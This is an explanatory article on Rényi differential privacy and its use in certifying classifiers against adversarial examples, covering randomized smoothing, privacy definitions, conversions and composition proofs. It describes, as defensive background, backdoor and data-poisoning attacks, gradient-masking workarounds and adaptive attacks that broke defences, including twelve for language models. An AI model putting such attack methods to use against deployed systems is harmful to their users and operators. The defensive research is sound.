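# Rényi differential privacy as a tool for robustness guarantees

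## Robustness certificates and differential privacy: the background

Rényi differential privacy is a mathematical condition on procedures that use randomness. It limits how much the probabilities of a procedure's outputs can shift when its input changes slightly. The shift is measured with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Mironov (2017) proposed the condition in *Rényi Differential Privacy* to limit how much a published statistic can reveal about any one person in a database, but the input need not be a database of people. Machine learning researchers have applied the same kind of limit to images and training sets, where they can use it to prove that an attacker who makes small changes cannot alter a classifier's answer. The argument draws on work in classifier robustness and differential privacy, two fields that developed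 separately.

### Attacks on classifiers

A classifier maps an input, such as a photograph, to a label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier return a wrong label. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that labels a picture of a panda correctly but mislabels a second picture that looks identical to the human eye.

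Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used numerical optimisation to search for a very small change that would flip a network's answer, and found one for every network and sample they tried. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a scale where black and white are 0 and 1) reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%, so the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

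Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation of why small changes to an input can change a network's label. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n input values, and an attacker shifts each value by a small step s, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the weights have average magnitude m, the score rises by s·m·n. With s = 0.007, m = 0.1 and n = 10,000, it rises by 7. If the steps had random signs instead, they would mostly cancel, and the typical change would be about 0.07 if every weight had magnitude 0.1. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same attack to work. In their experiment, a step of 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, changed the label that a large image network gave to a photograph.

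Attackers can also tamper with a classifier's training data. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary inserts or modifies some of the training examples. The adversary may aim to degrade the model's accuracy overall or to change its output on a few chosen inputs. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, such as a small yellow square, to some training images and gives them a label of his choice. He later adds the same pattern to a test image so that the model assigns it that label. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data, so a guarantee against them must cover changes to both at once.

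### Why defences kept failing

Most attacks on a trained network follow the gradient, the direction in which a small step in the input raises the network's error fastest. Many early defences worked by leaving the attacker with no usable gradient, often without their designers intending it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference. All were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on hiding the gradient, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partially.

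One technique from Athalye and colleagues shows how little protection masking gives. Some defences pass the image through a clean-up step that has no useful gradient before it reaches the network. Because the cleaned image looks much like the original, they ran the clean-up step as usual when computing the network's output, but treated it as if it left the image unchanged when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but following it for many steps still leads to an adversarial example.

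Researchers began to run adaptive attacks, which they designed against the particular defence under study. By 2020 nearly all new defence papers reported some, but this did not settle whether the defences worked. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and, using existing tools, reduced the accuracy of every one under attack to substantially below the published figure. The original evaluations had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without working out how to adapt it to the new one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports much the same outcome for twelve defences of language models.

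Some defences held up. Adversarial training, in which the designer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network their correct labels, kept 47% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs in tests by Athalye and colleagues. But the only evidence for any single prediction is that a particular attack found no adversarial example. Athalye and colleagues note that a defender has to rule out every possible attack, because an attacker needs only one to succeed.

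### Certificates and norm balls

A robustness certificate is a proof that, for a classifier f, an input x and a stated set of changes, f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ in the set, including changes that no known attack would find. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods, which determine whether a harmful change exists, from conservative methods, which either prove that none exists or return no verdict. Certificates from Rényi differential privacy are conservative, so the method may return no verdict on an input that is safe.

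A robustness certificate proves that a classifier's label stays the same for every input in a stated set, which for images is usually a norm ball. It doesn't prove that the label is correct, and it doesn't cover inputs outside the set.

A norm measures the size of a change. For example, a grey image of four pixels might have brightness values 120, 60, 200 and 90 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and a change might raise the first to 123 and lower the second to 56.

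- The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes: 3 + 4 = 7.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(3² + 4²) = 5.
- The ℓ∞ norm keeps only the largest single change: 4.

The norm ball of radius r around an image contains every image at distance r or less. With r = 5, the altered image above lies inside the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls and outside the ℓ1 ball. If the attacker had raised all four pixels by 5, the result would still lie in the ℓ∞ ball, but its ℓ2 distance would be 10 and its ℓ1 distance 20.

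Radii in different norms are hard to compare because the gap between the norms grows with the number of pixels. With brightness rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel value by the full 255 levels, 100 values by 25 levels each, or 1,000 by 8, according to Cohen and colleagues. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 change of 1.0 spread evenly over all of them moves each by about two thirds of one level. An attacker with an ℓ∞ allowance of 0.031, the figure in most of the tests by Athalye and colleagues, can move every value by 8 levels, which on an image of that size is an ℓ2 distance of about 12. A certificate for an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 therefore gives little protection against that attacker.

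### The smoothed classifier

Proving anything directly about a large neural network is hard. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues put the limit of exact methods at networks with about 100,000 internal activations. Smoothing gets around the difficulty by changing the classifier. Given any base classifier f, the smoothed classifier g adds random noise to the input many times and returns the label that f predicts most often:

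g(x) = the label c that maximises Pr[f(x + η) = c], where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

Here η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each pixel value. Suppose f labels 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph, 800 as "panda", 150 as "bear" and the rest as other animals. Then g returns "panda", and the estimates for the two leading probabilities are p1 = 0.80 and p2 = 0.15.

The smoothed classifier must change more gradually than the base classifier f, whose answer may change abruptly from one image to the next. When an attacker moves the image by a distance much smaller than σ, the distributions of noisy copies before and after the move overlap almost entirely, so p1 and p2 cannot change much, whatever f is. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) used inequalities from differential privacy to turn this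 into a certificate, under the name PixelDP. Cohen and colleagues later found the exact radius for Gaussian noise.

Smoothing reduces a classifier's ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the accuracy of the smoothed classifiers that Cohen and colleagues trained fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.0. The label probabilities are estimated by sampling, so in practice the certificate holds with a chosen high confidence, not with certainty. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists two other drawbacks: the method requires heavy computation, and its certified radii are typically smaller than changes too slight for a person to notice.

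### Differential privacy

Differential privacy began with *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, which Dwork, McSherry and colleagues first published in 2006. The paper considers a trusted curator who holds a sensitive database and answers questions about it. Exact answers can reveal information about individuals. If a hospital reports 129 diabetic patients on Monday and 130 on Tuesday, anyone who knows that Alice was the only new admission can infer that she has diabetes.

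Their remedy was to randomise the answer. A mechanism is a randomised procedure that maps an input, here a dataset, to a random output. Two datasets are adjacent if one contains the data of a single additional person and they otherwise agree. (Another convention replaces one person's record and keeps the size fixed. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a guarantee of ε under the first convention becomes 2ε under the second.) A mechanism M satisfies ε-differential privacy, or ε-DP, if for all adjacent datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs

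Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The factor e^ε is about 1.11 for ε = 0.1 and about 2.72 for ε = 1. D and D′ are interchangeable, so the inequality limits the change in both directions. Including Alice's record therefore changes the probability of any harm she fears from the publication by at most that factor. Differential privacy does not protect her from inferences based on facts about people in general. If the study shows that smoking is associated with lung disease, anyone who knows that she smokes can infer that she is at higher risk, and could have done so without her record in the data.

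Differential privacy bounds the ratio of output probabilities rather than their difference, because a mechanism can keep the difference small and still expose people's records. For example, a mechanism might publish the complete record of one person chosen at random from n. Replacing Alice's record with someone else's changes the probability of any output set by at most 1/n, which is small for large n, but the mechanism exposes somebody every time it runs. A finite bound on the ratio rules this mechanism out, because Alice's record has a positive probability of being published under one dataset and zero under the other.

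The amount of noise a mechanism needs depends on the sensitivity of the query f, the largest amount by which its answer can differ between adjacent datasets. When answers are lists of numbers, sensitivity depends on the norm. Δ1 is the largest ℓ1 distance between the two answers, and Δ2 is the largest ℓ2 distance. The Laplace mechanism adds independent noise to each number, drawn from the Laplace distribution, a two-sided exponential curve, with scale Δ1/ε. For a single number, the density of output y is proportional to exp(−ε|y − f(D)|/Δ1). Since f(D) and f(D′) differ by at most Δ1, switching datasets changes the exponent by at most ε, so the mechanism is ε-differentially private.

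### A counting query with numbers

Suppose 130 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have diabetes, and without Alice the count would be 129. One person changes a count by at most 1, so Δ1 = 1. Laplace noise of scale 1/ε is the usual choice for a single count, according to a NIST post. With ε = 0.5, the scale is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.8. The published figure falls within 6 of the true count 95% of the time, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

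The probability that the published figure is 132 or more is ½·e^(−2/2) ≈ 0.184 with Alice in the data and ½·e^(−3/2) ≈ 0.112 without her. The ratio is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, exactly the limit. A reader who sees a high figure therefore gains only weak evidence that Alice is diabetic.

The Gaussian mechanism adds noise from the normal distribution instead, and it cannot satisfy ε-DP for any ε, because far out in the tail the ratio of the two densities grows without bound. Hence the relaxed definition, (ε, δ)-DP, which allows a small additive term:

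Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Mironov quotes the standard condition that, for ε < 1, noise with σ > √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ2/ε is enough. For the diabetes count with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 9.7. With a true count of 130, the density ratio exceeds e^0.5 only when the published figure is above 176, which happens less than once in a million runs.

For a single count, the Gaussian mechanism is worse than the Laplace mechanism because it adds more than three times as much noise and gives a weaker guarantee. But it adds less noise when many numbers are published at once. Suppose the hospital publishes 100 counts and Alice could affect each by 1. Then Δ1 = 100 but Δ2 = √100 = 10, so the Laplace noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 283 and the Gaussian noise about 97. The difference can be very large for an image, which is a list of many thousands of numbers.

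The δ is hard to interpret. People often describe the definition as "ε-DP except with probability δ", and Mironov objects that this hides what happens in the exceptional cases. Privacy might weaken a little, or the mechanism might reveal the secret outright, and a single pair (ε, δ) is compatible with both. The usual advice is to keep δ far below one divided by the number of people in the data. A Gaussian mechanism also satisfies a range of pairs. The noise level above gives (0.5, 0.00001) and also roughly (0.59, 0.0000001), so quoting either pair alone leaves out information about the mechanism. This difficulty is partly why Mironov proposed a new definition.

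Differential privacy has long been used in practice. According to NIST, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed it. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives organisations official guidance on how to assess such guarantees.

### The common form

Smoothing and differential privacy both add noise to a computation so that a small change in the input changes the output distribution only slightly. Dwork and colleagues describe their condition as a Lipschitz condition, which limits how far the output distribution can move per unit of distance between inputs. They leave the choice of distance open, so the condition fits both cases. If distance is the number of people whose records differ, the condition protects privacy. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records, and measured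 distance with an ℓp norm, so that adjacent inputs became images within a norm ball of each other. For poisoning, the input is the training set, and adjacent sets differ in as many examples as the attacker can corrupt. For a backdoor, the input is the training set and the test image together.

Differential privacy requires the output distributions to be close for every pair of adjacent inputs, regardless of which output is most likely. A robustness certificate, by contrast, guarantees that the most likely label at one particular input stays the most likely when that input is perturbed. Closeness of the two distributions ensures this only if the gap between p1 and p2, the probabilities of the two most likely labels, is too large for the permitted shift to close.

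## Mironov's definition of Rényi differential privacy

Mironov argued that (ε, δ)-DP is not well suited to either of its main uses, describing Gaussian noise and adding up the privacy loss of several computations. Gaussian noise satisfies a curve of (ε, δ) pairs, as in the hospital count example, and no single pair describes it fully.

Adding up costs makes this worse. Suppose an analyst runs k mechanisms on the same data, each of them (ε, δ)-DP. The standard theorem guarantees (ε′, kδ + δ′)-DP for the whole, with

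ε′ = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

for any positive δ′ the analyst likes. He has to pick a point on each mechanism's curve and then a value of δ′, and if he later combines the result with other computations he has to choose again. Finding the best overall guarantee for mechanisms with different pairs is #P-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. The theorem can also be loose. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, note that it overstates the cost of answering k queries with independent Gaussian noise.

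### Rényi divergence

Mironov's alternative takes an average over the whole distribution of the likelihood ratio. Let P and Q be the output distributions of a mechanism on two adjacent inputs. The likelihood ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the number of times more probable the output x is under P than under Q. For an order α > 1, the Rényi divergence is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E_{x∼Q}[(P(x)/Q(x))^α],

where the logarithm is natural and E_{x∼Q} denotes the average over outputs drawn from Q. Moving one factor of the ratio into the average turns it into an average over P:

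e^{D_α(P‖Q)} = (E_{x∼P}[(P(x)/Q(x))^{α−1}])^{1/(α−1)}.

The right-hand side is a power mean of the likelihood ratio. At α = 2 it is the arithmetic mean. As α falls towards 1, it approaches the geometric mean, whose logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, E_{x∼P}[log(P(x)/Q(x))]. As α tends to infinity, it approaches the largest ratio over all outputs. A power mean never decreases as its exponent increases, so D_α never decreases as α increases.

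Rényi divergence can change when its two distributions are swapped. Suppose a mechanism answers "high" or "low", each with probability 0.5, when Alice's record is in the data (distribution P). Without her record, it answers "high" with probability 0.9 and "low" with probability 0.1 (distribution Q). The likelihood ratio P/Q is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for "high" and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for "low". The divergence of order 2 is the log of the mean ratio under P. That mean is 0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 5 ≈ 2.78, so D_2(P‖Q) = log 2.78 ≈ 1.02. With P and Q swapped, the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, the mean under Q is 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.64, and D_2(Q‖P) = log 1.64 ≈ 0.49.

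| Order α | D_α(P‖Q) | D_α(Q‖P) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (limit) | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.53 | 0.58 |
| ∞ (limit) | 1.61 | 0.59 |

At order 2, the answer "low" contributes 2.5 of the total of 2.78. At order 10, it contributes nearly all of the total, and the divergence is already close to its limit, log 5. The two columns differ because the divergence is not symmetric. "Low" is five times as probable under P as under Q, but no output is more than 1.8 times as probable under Q as under P.

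### The privacy condition

A mechanism M satisfies (α, ε)-RDP if

D_α(M(D)‖M(D′)) ≤ ε

for all adjacent inputs D and D′. Adjacency works both ways, so the condition limits the divergence in both directions. At α = ∞ it is exactly ε-DP, because it caps the largest likelihood ratio at e^ε. At a finite order it caps only an average, so a few improbable outputs may have very large ratios. This is how Gaussian noise can satisfy the condition without satisfying ε-DP for any ε.

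Rényi divergence is asymmetric, and D_α(P‖Q) can be infinite at orders where D_α(Q‖P) is finite. Zhou and Liu (2026), in *On Inherent Privacy of Posterior Sampling*, found that this can happen when a procedure publishes one random draw from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution of a model's parameters given the data, and adjacent datasets differ by an added or removed record. It also happens with two Gaussians of different widths. If P has variance 2, Q has variance 1 and both have mean zero, D_α(Q‖P) is finite at every order, but D_α(P‖Q) is finite only for α below 2, because P puts much more probability than Q on values far from zero.

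A mechanism usually satisfies the condition at many orders, with a larger ε at higher orders. Mironov proposed describing a mechanism by its Rényi curve ε(α), which collects these bounds, instead of by a single pair. In practice, a few points on the curve are enough. He computed guarantees for up to 100 repetitions of a mixture of three mechanisms and got nearly identical results with the best possible order and with the best of 13 fixed orders.

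### Curves for common kinds of noise

For Gaussian noise the curve is a straight line, and the derivation takes a few lines of algebra. Let P = N(0, σ²) and Q = N(μ, σ²), where μ is the difference between the two exact answers. The average in the definition is the integral of P(x)^α Q(x)^{1−α}, whose exponent is −1/(2σ²) times

αx² + (1 − α)(x − μ)² = (x − (1 − α)μ)² − α(α − 1)μ².

The squared term on the right is that of another Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so it integrates to 1. What remains is the constant factor exp(α(α − 1)μ²/(2σ²)). Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives

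D_α(N(0, σ²)‖N(μ, σ²)) = αμ²/(2σ²).

If the answer is a list of numbers with independent noise on each, the divergences of the coordinates add up, and μ² becomes the squared ℓ2 distance between the two lists. The Gaussian mechanism therefore has the curve ε(α) = αΔ2²/(2σ²). The ratio Δ2/σ determines this curve, and therefore every (ε, δ) pair that the mechanism satisfies.

A computer cannot sample exactly from a continuous distribution, and careless rounding can reveal private data in the output's last digits. In *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy*, Canonne, Kamath and Steinke (2020) analysed a version of Gaussian noise that takes only whole-number values and can be sampled exactly. They proved that the Rényi divergence of order α between two such distributions with whole-number centres μ and ν is at most α(μ − ν)²/(2σ²), so the discrete version gives the same guarantee as the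 continuous one.

Mironov also worked out the curves for two mechanisms that satisfy ε-DP. Laplace noise of scale λ, on a query with sensitivity 1, has the curve

ε(α) = (1/(α − 1)) · log[ (α/(2α − 1)) e^{(α−1)/λ} + ((α − 1)/(2α − 1)) e^{−α/λ} ].

Randomised response is a method for yes-or-no questions that returns the true answer with probability p and the opposite answer otherwise. Its curve is

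ε(α) = (1/(α − 1)) · log[ p^α(1 − p)^{1−α} + (1 − p)^α p^{1−α} ].

The table gives values for three mechanisms. The Laplace and randomised-response mechanisms both satisfy ε-DP with ε = 0.5, and the Gaussian noise has the same standard deviation as the Laplace noise.

| Mechanism (sensitivity 1) | α → 1 | α = 2 | α = 10 | α → ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laplace, λ = 2 | 0.107 | 0.200 | 0.429 | 0.5 |
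| Randomised response, p = 0.622 | 0.122 | 0.227 | 0.447 | 0.5 |
| Gaussian, σ = 2.83 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.625 | ∞ |

The Gaussian noise protects better than the Laplace noise up to about order 6 and worse at higher orders. The better choice depends on how much weight the user puts on rare, highly revealing outputs.

### How far a probability can move

A divergence is an average, but a person deciding whether to join a database wants to know how much more likely a bad outcome becomes. Mironov answers this with an inequality that he took from cryptography and calls probability preservation. If D_α(P‖Q) ≤ ε, then for every event A

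P(A) ≤ (e^ε · Q(A))^{(α−1)/α}.

The proof uses Hölder's inequality, which bounds the integral of a product fg by (∫f^a)^{1/a} · (∫g^b)^{1/b} for non-negative f and g whenever 1/a + 1/b = 1. Take a = α and b = α/(α − 1), and split the density P into the factors

f = P · Q^{−(α−1)/α} and g = Q^{(α−1)/α}.

Integrating over A then gives

P(A) ≤ (∫_A P^α Q^{1−α})^{1/α} · Q(A)^{(α−1)/α}.

The integral over A is at most the integral over all outputs, which equals e^{(α−1)D_α(P‖Q)}. Raising this to the power 1/α gives at most e^{ε(α−1)/α}, which completes the proof. Exchanging P and Q and solving for P(A) gives the matching lower bound, P(A) ≥ e^{−ε} Q(A)^{α/(α−1)}. Certificates for classifiers use the same inequalities, where A is the event that the classifier assigns a particular label to a noisy input.

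Mironov gives the example of a mechanism with (10, 0.1)-RDP, where an event that has probability 0.5 on one input has a probability between 0.419 and 0.586 on any adjacent input. The range is wider in relative terms for rarer events: a probability of 0.001 can become anything from 0.00042 to 0.00218, and a probability of one in a million can rise by a factor of 4.36. Under ε-DP the factor would be at most e^ε, however rare the event. The Rényi condition allows a larger factor because a large ratio on a very improbable set of outputs hardly changes the average. Mironov concedes that this makes the guarantee harder to use, since a person has to estimate the baseline risk before judging the increase.

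The inequality can be tightened. Grouping outputs into an event and its complement cannot increase the Rényi divergence, so the privacy bound also holds for the resulting two-outcome distributions. *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy* (Riess, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) shows that these two-outcome bounds, applied in both directions, determine exactly which probabilities are possible. Solving them for Mironov's example narrows the range from 0.419–0.586 to about 0.422–0.578.

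The gap matters more when the divergence is tiny. At ε = 0 the two distributions are identical, yet at order 2 the bound from Hölder's inequality still allows an event with probability 0.25 under one distribution to have probability 0.5 under the other. Mironov listed this as an open problem. The two-outcome condition avoids this defect because at ε = 0 it forces the two probabilities to be equal.

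A user who knows the whole curve can choose the order that gives the smallest bound. For Gaussian noise, write c = μ²/(2σ²) and L = log(1/Q(A)). If L > c, the best order is √(L/c), and the upper bound becomes

P(A) ≤ exp(−(√L − √c)²).

Suppose the centre moves by half a standard deviation, so c = 0.125. For an event of probability 0.001, the bound is 0.0057, while the largest probability such a shift can produce is 0.0048. For an event of probability 0.5, the bound is 0.80 and the true maximum is 0.69. Applying the lower bound to the complementary event tightens the upper bound from 0.80 to 0.76, still well above the true maximum.

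### Converting to (ε, δ)-DP

Regulators and users often want a guarantee in the older form, and a Rényi bound implies one. Draw an output from P. The likelihood ratio raised to the power α − 1 has an average of at most e^{(α−1)ε}. By Markov's inequality, the ratio then exceeds a threshold β with probability at most (e^ε/β)^{α−1}. Setting this probability equal to δ gives log β = ε + log(1/δ)/(α − 1). Outputs with ratios above β add at most δ to the probability of any event, and everywhere else P is at most β times Q. Hence (α, ε)-RDP implies

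(ε + log(1/δ)/(α − 1), δ)-DP for every δ between 0 and 1.

Mironov reached the same formula through probability preservation and proved the slightly stronger result that the probability of any event is at most the larger of the two terms in the (ε, δ)-DP inequality, not just their sum. The Markov step is also relevant to his complaint about δ, because it shows that the chance of an output multiplying an observer's odds by more than β falls steadily as β grows, and that the chance of it removing all doubt is zero. At order 2, the first chance falls in proportion to 1/β.

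For Gaussian noise, choosing the best order turns the formula into c + 2√(c log(1/δ)), with c = Δ2²/(2σ²). The hospital's count of diabetic patients has σ ≈ 9.7, so c ≈ 0.0053. The formula gives 0.50 for δ = 0.00001 and 0.59 for δ = 0.0000001. Both pairs follow from the single number c, although they earlier seemed to be separate facts about the mechanism.

The conversion wastes something. It charges the full probability of every output whose ratio exceeds β, although (ε, δ)-DP counts only the part of P that exceeds β times Q. *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019) refined the conversion with a geometric argument about two-outcome tests, and Canonne and colleagues later gave a short direct proof of the formula now in common use:

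ε′ = ε + log(1 − 1/α) + (log(1/δ) − log α)/(α − 1).

For a fixed ε′, the newer formula multiplies Mironov's δ by (1 − 1/α)^α/(α − 1), which is always below 1. At order 47.5, the best order for the hospital count under the original conversion, δ shrinks by a factor of about 128. If δ stays at 0.00001 and the order is chosen again, ε′ falls from 0.50 to 0.39. The exact value for Gaussian noise is about 0.35, so the newer formula removes roughly three quarters of the original conversion's excess over it. The tighter bound also lets an algorithm run for longer under the same guarantee, hence the title of *A Better Bound Gives a Hundred Rounds* (2020).

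*Three Variants of Differential Privacy* (2020) gives the optimal conversion from a bound at a single order. Canonne and colleagues implemented it alongside their own conversion and got very similar results, but the optimal conversion was numerically unstable for small δ. In *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)*, Sato (2026) checked Mironov's conversion and its successors with a proof assistant, software that verifies every step of a proof.

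Riess and colleagues determined the strongest guarantee that follows from a whole curve of Rényi bounds. The best method converts the bound at each order separately and keeps the strongest result at each point, including orders between 0.5 and 1, which Mironov left out of his definition. For every point on the resulting limit, they constructed a form of randomised response that satisfies the curve and reaches that point, so no rule that uses only the curve can do better. The method gives the exact guarantee for symmetric randomised response, but it is loose for Gaussian noise because mechanisms with weaker protection satisfy the same straight-line bound.

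### Concentrated differential privacy and the moments accountant

Mironov built on two earlier ideas that use the same mathematics. Concentrated differential privacy, which Dwork and Rothblum introduced in 2016, limits the mean of the log-likelihood ratio and requires its deviations from the mean to be about as rare as a Gaussian's. Bun and Steinke found that further computation on the output can break this condition. They replaced it with zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, which requires

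D_α(M(D)‖M(D′)) ≤ ξ + ρα for every α > 1,

usually with ξ = 0. The condition is a straight line that the Rényi curve must stay below at every order. Gaussian noise meets it with equality when ρ = Δ2²/(2σ²).

For other mechanisms, the line can be a poor fit. Bun and Steinke proved that every ε-DP mechanism satisfies zCDP with ρ = ε²/2. For the Laplace noise in the table above, the resulting bound is 0.25 at order 2, where the curve is at 0.200, and 1.25 at order 10, where the curve is at 0.429. Some mechanisms have no such line. If a mechanism's output distributions on two adjacent inputs are the Gaussians of variance 2 and 1 from the earlier example, the divergence is infinite from order 2 upwards, so the mechanism cannot satisfy zCDP, but it can still satisfy RDP at order 1.5.

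In return, zCDP gives a stronger guarantee than RDP at a single order. The probability that the log-likelihood ratio exceeds ρ + λ is at most e^{−λ²/(4ρ)}. For large λ, this bound shrinks much faster than the one Markov's inequality gives from RDP at any fixed order.

Abadi and colleagues devised the moments accountant in 2016 for one family of algorithms, private training methods in which each step computes an update from a random subset of the data and adds Gaussian noise. The accountant tracks the logarithm of the average of the likelihood ratio raised to a power k, for several values of k. In Mironov's terms, this quantity is k · D_{k+1}(P‖Q). Abadi and colleagues converted their totals to an (ε, δ) pair at the end and reported only that pair. Mironov defined privacy directly in terms of the tracked quantity, so the definition applies to any mechanism, and a user can publish the curve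 of values across k without the loss that conversion introduces.

Newer accountants for private training track the full privacy profile, which gives the smallest δ that the mechanism satisfies for every ε, and they lose nothing in conversion. Researchers have generally assumed that these accountants always give tighter guarantees than Rényi accounting. Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, found an exception when each training step uses a batch of fixed size and adjacent datasets differ in one replaced record. Both kinds of accountant replace the real output distributions with a worst-case pair. A profile accountant needs one pair that is at least as bad as the real distributions at every ε, which forces it to combine two worst cases. A Rényi accountant only needs a pair that is worst at a single order, so it can use a less pessimistic one. In Bok's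 numerical comparisons, this advantage outweighed the loss from converting the Rényi guarantee in many training settings, though not all.

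## Post-processing, composition and group privacy

Mironov showed how to extend a Rényi bound for one noisy answer and one changed record to three other cases. Further computation on the noisy output, such as a network turning a noisy image into a label, does not increase the bound. When a training algorithm takes thousands of noisy steps, the bounds for the steps add up. When several records change, as when an attacker alters fifty at once, the bound grows faster than the number of records.

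### Post-processing

If M is (α, ε)-RDP and g is any procedure, random or not, that works only from M's output, then g(M(D)) is also (α, ε)-RDP. This follows from the data-processing inequality:

D_α(g(P)‖g(Q)) ≤ D_α(P‖Q).

A deterministic g can only rename outputs or merge them. Renaming leaves every likelihood ratio unchanged. If g merges x1 and x2, the merged output has the ratio (P(x1) + P(x2))/(Q(x1) + Q(x2)), which is the average of the two old ratios, weighted by Q. The divergence increases with the Q-weighted average of the ratio's α-th power. Since t^α is convex, the power of an average is at most the average of the powers, so merging cannot raise the divergence. If g is random, we can draw its random numbers in advance and attach them to M's output. They have the same distribution on both inputs, so attaching them doesn't change the ratios. The rest of g is deterministic, so the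 same argument applies.

Take a mechanism with three outputs:

| Output | Probability on D | Probability on D′ | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 |
| b | 0.20 | 0.100 | 2 |
| c | 0.79 | 0.899 | 0.88 |

The divergence of order 2 from D to D′ is 0.177. If g merges a and b, the merged output has probability 0.21 under D and 0.101 under D′, and the divergence falls to 0.123.

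A smoothed classifier adds noise to the image, so the whole network is post-processing. If an attacker moves the image by half a standard deviation of the noise, the two distributions of noisy images have Rényi divergence α/8 at order α, or 0.25 at order 2. The divergence between the label distributions is then at most 0.25 at order 2, whatever the network's depth or weights. Most networks stay below this limit. A classifier that draws a straight boundary midway between the two images reaches 0.15, and one that ignores the altered pixels has a divergence of zero. The bound holds only if the network never receives the original image, so it would not cover a later layer that received the clean image through a side channel.

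Some privacy definitions are not closed under post-processing. Dwork and Rothblum's original form of concentrated differential privacy is one, although Bun and Steinke note that post-processing can worsen its parameters by at most constant factors. Another is (ε, δ)-DP with δ read literally as the probability that the likelihood ratio exceeds e^ε. With e^ε = 2 and δ = 0.01, the mechanism in the table meets this condition, because only output a has a ratio above 2. Once g merges a and b, the merged output has probability 0.21 and a ratio of 2.08, so the condition fails. Ordinary (ε, δ)-DP still holds after the merger, since 0.21 is less than 2 × 0.101 + 0.01.

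Räisä, Koskela and Honkela (2026), in *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity*, found the same fault in work where the analyst fixes a minimum accuracy and reduces the noise until the result reaches it. The privacy bound then depends on the data and is itself random. A 2022 definition for this setting limits the probability that the privacy loss exceeds the reported ε. When the reported ε is constant, that is the literal reading of δ again, so post-processing can break it. Their Rényi version makes the reported ε part of the output and requires

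E_{(y, ε)∼M(D′)}[e^{(1−α)ε} · (P(y, ε)/Q(y, ε))^α] ≤ 1,

where P and Q are the output distributions on D and D′. With a constant ε this is the ordinary Rényi condition. It survives post-processing on the understanding that g may transform or discard the reported ε but cannot change what the mechanism originally reported. Without that convention the statement is hard even to formulate. If the reported bound varies between 0.1 and 10 and g throws it away, a new bound computed from y alone may have to be 10 every time.

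### Adaptive composition

An analyst often chooses the second question after seeing the answer to the first. Similarly, each training step computes its update at the parameters that earlier steps produced. Let f be (α, ε1)-RDP, and let g take both the data and the output x of f. If g is (α, ε2)-RDP for every fixed x, then the mechanism that publishes both outputs is (α, ε1 + ε2)-RDP.

Mironov's proof is a short calculation with integrals. Write p(x) for the density of the first result on D and p(y|x) for the density of the second result given the first, and write q for the same densities on D′. The density of the pair is the product of the two, so by definition the divergence D_α between the pairs satisfies

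e^{(α−1)D_α} = ∫∫ [p(x) p(y|x)]^α [q(x) q(y|x)]^{1−α} dy dx.

The factors that involve only x do not depend on y and can move outside the inner integral:

= ∫ p(x)^α q(x)^{1−α} { ∫ p(y|x)^α q(y|x)^{1−α} dy } dx.

For each x, the expression in braces is e^{α−1} raised to the power of the divergence between g's outputs on D and D′, with the same x given to both. By assumption it is at most e^{(α−1)ε2} whatever x is, so this constant can come out in front:

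≤ e^{(α−1)ε2} ∫ p(x)^α q(x)^{1−α} dx.

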